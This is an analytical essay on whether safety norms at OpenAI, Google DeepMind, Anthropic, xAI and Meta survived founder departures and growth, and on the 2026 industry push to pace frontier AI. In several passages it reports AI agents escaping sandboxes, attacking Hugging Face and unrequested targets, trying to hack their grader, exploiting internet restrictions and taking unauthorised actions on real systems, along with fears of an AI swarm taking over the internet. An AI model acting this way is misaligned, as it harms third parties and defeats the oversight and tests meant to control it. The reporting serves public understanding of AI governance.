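The forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* describes Brundage, who advised on AGI readiness, as one of the last of an old guard in safety and governance. When he left, he wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not disagree. Platformer first reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, whose leader became "chief futurist" and has since left too. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety into research in July 2026 and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

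OpenAI disputes the last row of the table. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that its research leaders reported to a new head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks. Brockman called this "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist.

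He may have a point, since a central safety team can write warnings that the people building the models never read. Many security organisations have moved their specialists into product teams for that reason. In early August OpenAI also slowed its next model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so someone there could evidently still get a model delayed. But a specialist who reports to the people shipping a product may find it harder to object than one backed by a separate team, and outsiders can't see how often that happens.

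The departures probably changed OpenAI's norms more than its reorganisations did. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both went to Anthropic. When the people who care most about caution move to the company that is already most cautious, the two companies grow further apart even if neither changes its policies. Some people have moved the other way, including Dylan Scandinaro, who joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 and ran preparedness that year.

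### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI needed more money, and in late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company. It restructured the following year. The non-profit foundation kept 26% of the shares, Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The foundation still appoints the directors. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the foundation formally controls the company, but that OpenAI has in practice become a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

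Gioino compared the mission statements in nine years of OpenAI's tax filings. The newest statement doesn't mention safety, an omission critics have emphasized, but it nearly matches the mission in the 2018 charter, so the omission is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. Two other deletions matter more. The promise to share plans and capabilities openly had disappeared from the filings by 2020. The newest filing also drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", five years after the company had stopped working that way, and OpenAI's filings have tended to lag behind its conduct.

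Musk sued over the abandoned non-profit mission and lost in May 2026. The jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so it never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise.

### DeepMind's search for independent oversight

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their norms by contract. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement barred military or intelligence use of its technology, according to Hassabis. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, but never publicly named its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have put their most powerful technology under independent oversight. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks.

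Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safeguards, meaning they would work whether or not anyone trusted Google. Later he worked to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be included when they discussed safety questions. People who favour persuasion over formal rules recommend much the same approach, and Hassabis had about a decade to make it work.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the company's founding norms failed. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO, co-wrote the announcement, then said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner sent Hassabis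 25 pages of proposed contract terms and ways to oversee them. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. A few weeks later Google signed a deal with reportedly fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Google hadn't told its staff about the deal, so Turner learned of it from a group chat.

Turner had also urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to take a stand, and hoped he would threaten to resign. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean had also backed Anthropic in a court brief during its dispute with the Pentagon, which took some courage. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped Google's deal. He guesses that Dean made no threat, because he believes a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. That inference is weak, since Google might have signed the same contract anyway.

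Turner also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Hassabis still wanted the old ban and lacked either the influence or the nerve to defend it. According to the 2025 announcement, democracies should lead in AI and work with governments on national security, and Hassabis may have come to believe that. If so, he had the influence he sought and used it to support a different policy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a leader lost an argument or changed his mind.

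Google also covered DeepMind's losses, which ran to hundreds of millions of pounds a year in the late 2010s. Once the founders had sold the company, they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, leaving Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge, and moments later Dean and several other senior researchers announced their departures (Fortune, 2026). Google DeepMind became the first of the five companies without a founder in day-to-day control. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that some employees saw a further weakening of a once independent unit, and it also describes pressure to move faster. Turner credited Dean with honouring his pledge in a note added to his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Delayed models and staff discontent are at least as likely to explain the timing. In any case,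 Google had dropped the weapons ban 18 months earlier, while Hassabis was still running the laboratory.

### Anthropic with all its founders

Anthropic kept all seven founders through its first five years, and it seems to have been unusually good at keeping other staff too. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. That year at least seven OpenAI researchers left for Meta, which was offering enormous pay packages. Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down, and that he had refused to raise individual salaries to match its offers because doing so would be unfair to everyone else.

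A shared mission may explain Anthropic's high retention, and the company does look for commitment to its mission when hiring. Its rapidly rising share value could also explain it. An employee who left in 2025 would have given up unvested stock in a company whose value was about to multiply, so high retention isn't clear evidence that employees believe in the mission.

One early norm was restraint. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of selling it, saying it didn't want to speed up the AI race. It released Claude to the public the next year, after others had shown what chatbots could do. By March 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, nearly triple the figure at the end of 2025, according to Goldman. It would be hard to defend a claim that 75% of the company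 is "public good" in the sense of Amodei's old memo, though nobody has worked out the actual share.

The most informative case is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which withdrew a 2023 promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. By Bicchieri's test, Anthropic had replaced something like a moral rule with a social norm, because it now accepts what others do as an excuse.

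Competition is the obvious explanation for this change, and it is the one the founders gave. Dilution or the loss of founders cannot easily explain it, since all seven were still there and controlled the votes, and at least one of them defended the change in public. The founders might say that their underlying norm, doing whatever makes the transition to advanced AI safer, never changed. That may be true, but almost any policy could satisfy a norm so general.

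Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms suggests the opposite. The "supply chain risk" label damaged its business with other companies, but Anthropic sued rather than give up its limits. It did not oppose all military work, since the American military had used Claude to help choose targets in Iran. Google's founding agreement with DeepMind had been much stricter than Anthropic's limits, yet Google ended up with some of the weakest terms. One difference is that Anthropic's founders, unlike DeepMind's, had never sold control of their company.

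The Long-Term Benefit Trust has not yet publicly faced a test like the one OpenAI's board failed in 2023. If the directors it appoints ever tried to remove Amodei, employees could threaten to leave, and they have far more money at stake than OpenAI's staff had then.

### Musk's company and Meta

Musk left OpenAI after failing to gain control of it. Altman testified that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested passing it to his children. In 2023 Musk founded xAI with 11 others. All 11 had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, a month after SpaceX bought the company at a $250 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). They included the head of pretraining and Musk's "right-hand operator". Musk said the company had not been built right the first time and that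 he was rebuilding it.

It is hard to say which norms left with xAI's co-founders. The company began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC found that it had dropped that status by May 2024, when most of the co-founders were still there and Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. Speed has clearly lasted as a norm. In February 2026, days after two co-founders had left, Musk told staff that "What matters is velocity and acceleration", as Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported. A founder with enough authority may be able to keep a norm going without the other founders, but he can also reverse it whenever he likes.

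Mark Zuckerberg's public position on releasing Meta's AI models became more cautious while his job and his control over shareholder votes stayed the same. In 2024 he published an essay arguing that companies should release AI models for anyone to download and modify. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

### Whether the relationships mattered

To Vima reports that by early 2026 Amodei was comparing the court case between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and likening OpenAI to a tobacco company. He called Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting President Trump "evil". Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts attacking OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot.

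The feud between Amodei and Altman affected the tone of the dispute over the Pentagon's terms much more clearly than its outcome. The two might have refused the terms together if they had trusted each other, but OpenAI would probably have signed whatever its leaders thought of Amodei, because government business was valuable and they had reason to fear the treatment Anthropic received. Google signed too, though its leaders had no comparable quarrel with Anthropic and its chief scientist had supported Anthropic in court.

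The evidence is stronger that relationships between leaders changed events in 2020 and 2023. Amodei's refusal to work with Brockman helped lead to his departure from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, and Sutskever's loss of trust in Altman began the crisis in which OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman. None of these companies offers a clear example of a good relationship between leaders preserving a norm that required sacrifice. Hassabis's long effort to build such a relationship with Google comes closest to a fair test of whether one could.

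### Growth and the survival of norms

If growth had worn these norms away, the oldest ones should have faded gradually as newcomers arrived. The dated promises show a different pattern.

| Norm | What happened | Staff at the time | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no need for financial return | Given up in 2019 | About 100 | Founders |
| OpenAI: help a safer rival | Missing from the 2026 principles | Thousands | Altman |
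| DeepMind: no military use | Google's ban dropped in 2025 | Thousands, within Google | Google, with Hassabis's public support |
| Anthropic: pause alone if safeguards lag | Withdrawn in early 2026 | Between 1,000 and 5,300 | Company, with all founders present |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Kept in 2026 despite penalties | Between 1,000 and 5,300 | No change |
| xAI: public benefit status | Dropped by May 2024 | Far fewer than in 2026 | Musk's company |

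Leaders changed all five of the norms that ended, usually while at least one founder was in charge. Founders often made the change themselves, whereas in the Stanford start-ups, blueprints lasted better under founders. One norm ended at a company of 100 people and another survived at a company of thousands, so size alone predicts little. Growth may still have mattered indirectly, because bigger models and staffs need more money, and the need for money comes up in almost every row of the table.

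This evidence also doesn't cover the norms that dilution would be most likely to damage, such as engineers' willingness to question a launch date. A company has to announce a change to a published policy, but a slight decline in that willingness goes unannounced. Boeing's 2016 survey detected that kind of change, or at least its result. The AI companies do not appear to have published anything similar.

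Four or five companies are too few to show much about whether keeping founders preserves norms. Even if it had no effect, the company that kept the most founders among four would have a one-in-four chance of having the best record on norms. The companies also aren't independent, since several of their founders once worked together and every company faced the same rush of investment after ChatGPT. Choosing a different six promises for the table could easily produce a different pattern.

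## The 2026 attempt by company leaders to slow development

Most of the companies' dated promises ended when a leader loosened a norm. Between July and December 2026, several of the same leaders tried to establish a new norm, pacing, at rival companies at the same time. The attempt is ongoing, but it is the most direct test so far of what a few leaders can do.

### A letter from inside the companies

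In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

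The request was modest, since nobody who signed promised to slow anything down or asked an employer to do so. A company that meant to keep racing until the tools existed could readily accept it. Many signatories were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Dario Amodei with his fellow founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Amodei is the only chief executive among the first 20 signatories listed, and none of the 20 works at SpaceXAI.

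Because company leaders such as Pachocki signed the letter, it is weak evidence that staff feel free to dissent. A junior researcher at OpenAI who saw his signature could sign without wondering what management would think. The letter is better evidence about expectations. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, commented that he signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to do it before the government got involved.

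The signatories made up well under a quarter of the staff of the frontier companies, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. Roughly a quarter was enough to change the norm in Centola's groups. Centola's minority also stood out in every encounter, while the signatories had to sign only once.

### The summer's incidents and the first pauses

The first real slowdowns followed accidents. OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

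Anthropic also had accidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which it had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all of these tests the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

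Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that researchers in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, worked on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work.

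Before the chief executives made any joint statements, both companies had, within weeks, ordered changes to the daily work of some of their staff. But these pauses were more like a worker at NUMMI pulling the cord than like pacing, because each responded to a particular fault and would end when the company had fixed it.

### A resignation, then nine hours in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, warning that the company was being reckless in continuing to develop advanced AI. Some colleagues publicly agreed. The resignation made headlines around the world (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and the next day *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) described a wider debate. By the end of the week, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House of Representatives to keep it in session and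 do something about AI.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the chief executives' statements on Saturday, 12 September. At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12.30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

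In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

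He had thought a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He wrote that people could learn a lot from current models, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever anyone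 else did, but the other two depended on other companies and governments.

Years of feuding did not stop four leaders from endorsing the same idea within a day, but nobody promised to slow down by a specific amount. Anthropic made the only firm commitment, which was to let people monitor it. That could still be valuable, since companies in the coordination game can pace development together more easily when their conduct can be checked.

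Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow development voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the effort was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the companies.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models later that month. *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), SnipVote's machine-written digest of a report in The Verge, dates the pause from 20 September, eight days after Altman's statement. Incidents again seem to have been the main cause. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a TechCrunch report, says that an agent working on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used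 a public chatbot service, which leaked users' images. Other agents got into government websites without permission.

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Ortutay, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

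On 30 November, eleven weeks after the first essay, Amodei published the second and announced most of Anthropic's own measures.

| When | Company | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training | A model escaped its sandbox |
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused some training for several weeks and reassigned about 150 product engineers | Unauthorised actions by Claude models |
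| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Began admitting embedded evaluators | Commitment of 12 September |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | To let safeguards catch up |
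| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | A first step towards a speed limit |

The six-week delay is the first entry on this list in which a company held back training without an accident prompting it. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one led to the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that advance capabilities.

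The pause in releases, which Eadicicco (2026) covers in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, could make joint pacing harder to sustain. Anthropic's existing models stay on sale, but a company that keeps developing new models without releasing them widens the gap between what it has and what outsiders can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap has this effect. Embedded evaluators would help, provided that rivals believe them.

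In their statements, Hassabis and Musk did not name any measures that Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI would take. Mark Zuckerberg was not among the four who spoke on 12 September, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Outsiders can therefore check whether Anthropic, and to some extent OpenAI, does what it announced, but those statements contain no measures to check at the other companies.

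OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and already had a more capable unreleased model, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). Releasing models doesn't break the September statements, since Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time over safety rather than halting development. That definition allows companies to keep doing a lot of development.

### How much time the measures buy

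Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates a much smaller effect. He finds that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The main reason is that Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Its researchers can keep testing ideas on existing models, and a run that starts in January can use what they have learned by then.

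The two men's claims about how much the delay matters are hard to reconcile. If research continues so smoothly that Anthropic loses only a few days of progress, it also gives up only a few days of its lead. Anthropic may lose sales by releasing its next product later, which would be a real sacrifice but would give safety work little extra time to catch up.

The 14-day wait sounds smaller but may do more, because it would apply repeatedly. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much both lengths would delay superintelligence. Lifland used the same model to estimate delays to two earlier milestones.

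| Wait before each new model is used in research | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

These figures are for a wait that applies throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. The wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

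Gould and Bostock point out that even the 60-day version falls well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50, but after reading the second essay he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

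Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Reuters' observation that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is far shorter than the one Amodei proposes for everyone. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as it would accept as a legal duty. Few published numbers come so close to measuring a leader's slack, though the comparison is rough because 14 days is a first trial that Anthropic might lengthen.

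### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In late November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit on AI models and promise not to cross it until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, about five hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called for a cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The industry could raise the cap as it became more confident in its safety methods. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

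Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower score usually means a more capable model. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 in 2022, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.76 and the best internal model scores 0.73. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

A limit at 0.70 would soon constrain OpenAI. By the end of 2025 the score had fallen by less than 0.10 from GPT-3.5's level, so it must have fallen by more than 0.16 over the next eleven months. At that rate OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two months. Agreeing to stop there would be a far bigger sacrifice than a six-week delay, at least if the monitoring took long to improve.

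It is doubtful that rivals could agree on the number. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and the score is the average prediction error per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 76. The one that reads the passage as 100 tokens scores 0.76, but the one that reads it as 110 tokens scores 0.69 and is already past the limit.

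Developers could correct for that, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also argues that companies could game the measure, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The paper describes a perplexity limit as good but weaker than other ways of pacing. Pachocki himself acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss progress made after pretraining. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals discussed in the industry. It predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

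In their essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories are following the same standards, and that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They wrote this eleven weeks after the leaders of four companies had publicly agreed with one another. The leaders' statements evidently hadn't made OpenAI confident that the others would pace their development, and gave it little reason to be, since they contained almost nothing a rival could check.

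### Why the leaders changed course

Amodei says he changed his mind, and the timing is consistent with this. He signed the letter in July, before Coxon resigned and before the rush in Congress. The letter's case rests on the automation of AI research, which is also the first of the two reasons in his essay. He had long believed in the danger, but he had changed his view of whether extra time would be useful.

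Security incidents explain the August and September pauses better than any general conviction does. Both companies stopped training soon after their models did something alarming, and both gave that as the reason. If Amodei's account of the November delay is true, incidents cannot directly explain it, although he had written in September that every company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

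The evidence that staff pressure influenced Amodei is mostly timing. His essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, and more than a thousand employees had already signed the letter. But he had probably begun earlier, since four days is a short time to write 3,800 words and commit a company to admitting outside evaluators. Coxon's resignation may have affected when he published the essay more than what he decided. Staff also did not threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

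Fear of legislation helps to explain why four rivals spoke on the same day. The midterm elections were 51 days away, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The leaders stayed interested after the elections, so they may have had other motives too, but the threat of legislation remained because a new Congress meets in January. Amodei also asks for a law that would let the government block his own company's training and releases. This suggests he isn't only trying to avoid regulation, though he might prefer a law based on his ideas to one based on Sanders's.

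Sacks's charge of self-interest is harder to test. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Amodei's company was winning the race whose rules he wanted to change, and was preparing to sell shares. Rules that slow every company down could preserve the leading company's position. But Musk's company was behind, and it would benefit if the leading companies slowed down and it didn't. Since commercial advantage can explain an endorsement whether the endorser's company is ahead or behind, the endorsements are poor evidence for or against the charge.

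Actions are better evidence, and Anthropic did roughly what Sacks had dared it to do, on a small scale. It delayed a model and stopped releasing new ones without waiting for the government. In an interview released on 12 September, Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. It is uncertain how much these decisions cost the companies. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, after falling below their offer price the week before. The announcement came after the share offering, so the offering did not test whether investors would accept a delay.

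One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised a more basic doubt. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be moving on to later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would barely set the company back. Another reader replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Exposure seems likely if the pause were an outright lie, but less likely if it merely coincided with a period when no pretraining was planned. Embedded evaluators could settle this by publishing the original training schedule.

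Amodei's theory of a race to the top also makes his motives harder to judge. He argues that a company can push its rivals towards safer practices more strongly if it leads, which gives him a principled reason to stay in front as well as a commercial one. He concedes in a footnote that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz stresses this concession because it means that Anthropic could give up first place and keep much of its influence. He also thinks that racing to the front encourages others to race.

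The incidents best explain the first pauses, and politics best explains the timing of the September statements. The November delay is the strongest evidence that a leader's convictions made a difference, because no accident forced it. However, Lifland estimates that it gains only two or three days.

### What leaders say and what staff do

The leaders changed their public position in nine hours, but it is much harder to find out whether their employees now expect one another to slow development.

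Weeks before Amodei announced the delay, outside reviewers from METR who had seen Anthropic's data concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is the best evidence from inside a company, and it is discouraging. However, much of that acceleration must have happened before September, and the review came too early to show the effect of the November measures. Another review in mid-2027 would be more informative.

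The staff moves are more concrete. A hundred people are only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they presumably make up a much larger share of the teams that do most to advance its models. Their daily habits will change if they stay in safety work for a year. But Anthropic planned for the engineers it moved in the summer to return as soon as they had met a set of criteria. If it does the same with this group, it will have dealt with a list of problems but may keep its old habits.

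Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Outsiders could not have detected this gradual dilution from the companies' published promises. Five people are a small sample, though, and those who have left may be the most disappointed. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and some of its prominent members now regard Anthropic as a threat. On the day the company listed its shares, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. If people like them stop applying for jobs there, a smaller share of recruits will arrive with the founders' norm of caution, and in the growth model that share determines the company's eventual norms.

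The delay may have the opposite effect. Most of Anthropic's employees joined in the past two years and had only heard about the founders holding back the first Claude in 2022. Now they have seen firsthand their leaders hold back a model, much as Weber's newcomers watched a group cooperate before they joined it. What they learn from it probably depends on whether Amodei decides in January that the safety work is good enough to start training.

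## Persuasion, social design and regulation

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause training in 2026, though no law required it. They acted within weeks of the accidents that alarmed them, and a new statute would have taken much longer. But the pauses were short, and the companies can end such pauses whenever they choose.

### What persuasion can do that law can't

The usual argument for persuasion is that it is faster than regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress may need to act. The four leaders who endorsed a slowdown in September took nine hours to do so. But although new laws are slow, governments can use their existing powers very quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) notes that Washington had intervened twice in about five weeks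 to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

Legislators may also write a bad law. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed statute could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Mistakes made through persuasion are easier to correct, since a chief executive who adopts a useless test can drop it the next week.

Some good conduct is also hard to write into a rule. A law can require a safety test, but it can't make the tester curious about an odd result. The oil company BP shows the danger of concentrating on what can be counted. BP said that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and 11 men died on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report by the US commission on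 that disaster, explains that BP's managers measured and rewarded the avoidance of slips and sprains while neglecting the hazards that cause explosions. A legal target for injuries would have made BP look successful. The commission concluded that government oversight alone could not reduce the risks as far as possible.

Norms can also spread to countries where a statute doesn't apply. American nuclear operators share inspections and safety lessons with companies in China, Romania and the United Arab Emirates through a world association. The evidence from AI companies is less encouraging so far. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they would handle catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three had done so, although five of the non-Chinese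 signatories hadn't either.

A short post on an AI safety forum lists three levers of social influence: government policy, the actions of companies, and the behaviour of individuals who follow norms without much coordination. It argues that people undervalue the third, and points out that a new American government would have little reason to replace civil servants en masse if their individual choices didn't matter. But the post is mostly about ordinary people resisting AI, so it gives little support to the idea of winning over chief executives.

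### Early plans for changing the companies

Thane Ruthenis argued for persuading industry leaders in *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022). A few researchers produce much of the progress and a few companies pay for most of it, so he thought convincing "just a few people" might double the time available. He considered lobbying governments much riskier because it would probably lead to poorly targeted bans full of loopholes, and compulsory safety committees would be useless if companies filled them with yes-men.

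Ruthenis expected leaders to be hard to convince because they had already heard and dismissed the arguments. Based on research on public opinion, he thought that new facts seldom change the minds of people who know a subject well, and that framing familiar facts differently works better. He also wanted to find a fact that would change researchers' incentives once it became common knowledge among them, though he suspected this idea was too clever to work.

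Much of what he wanted from leaders has since happened. Several now say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, and the July 2026 letter made such concern common knowledge, but accepting the danger has not stopped leaders from racing.

Some companies planned to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. In 2023 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, argued that this would work only if everyone with any power, including engineers, saw being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He thought this readiness had to be among a company's top three priorities, whereas people at AI companies seemed to put it in their top seven.

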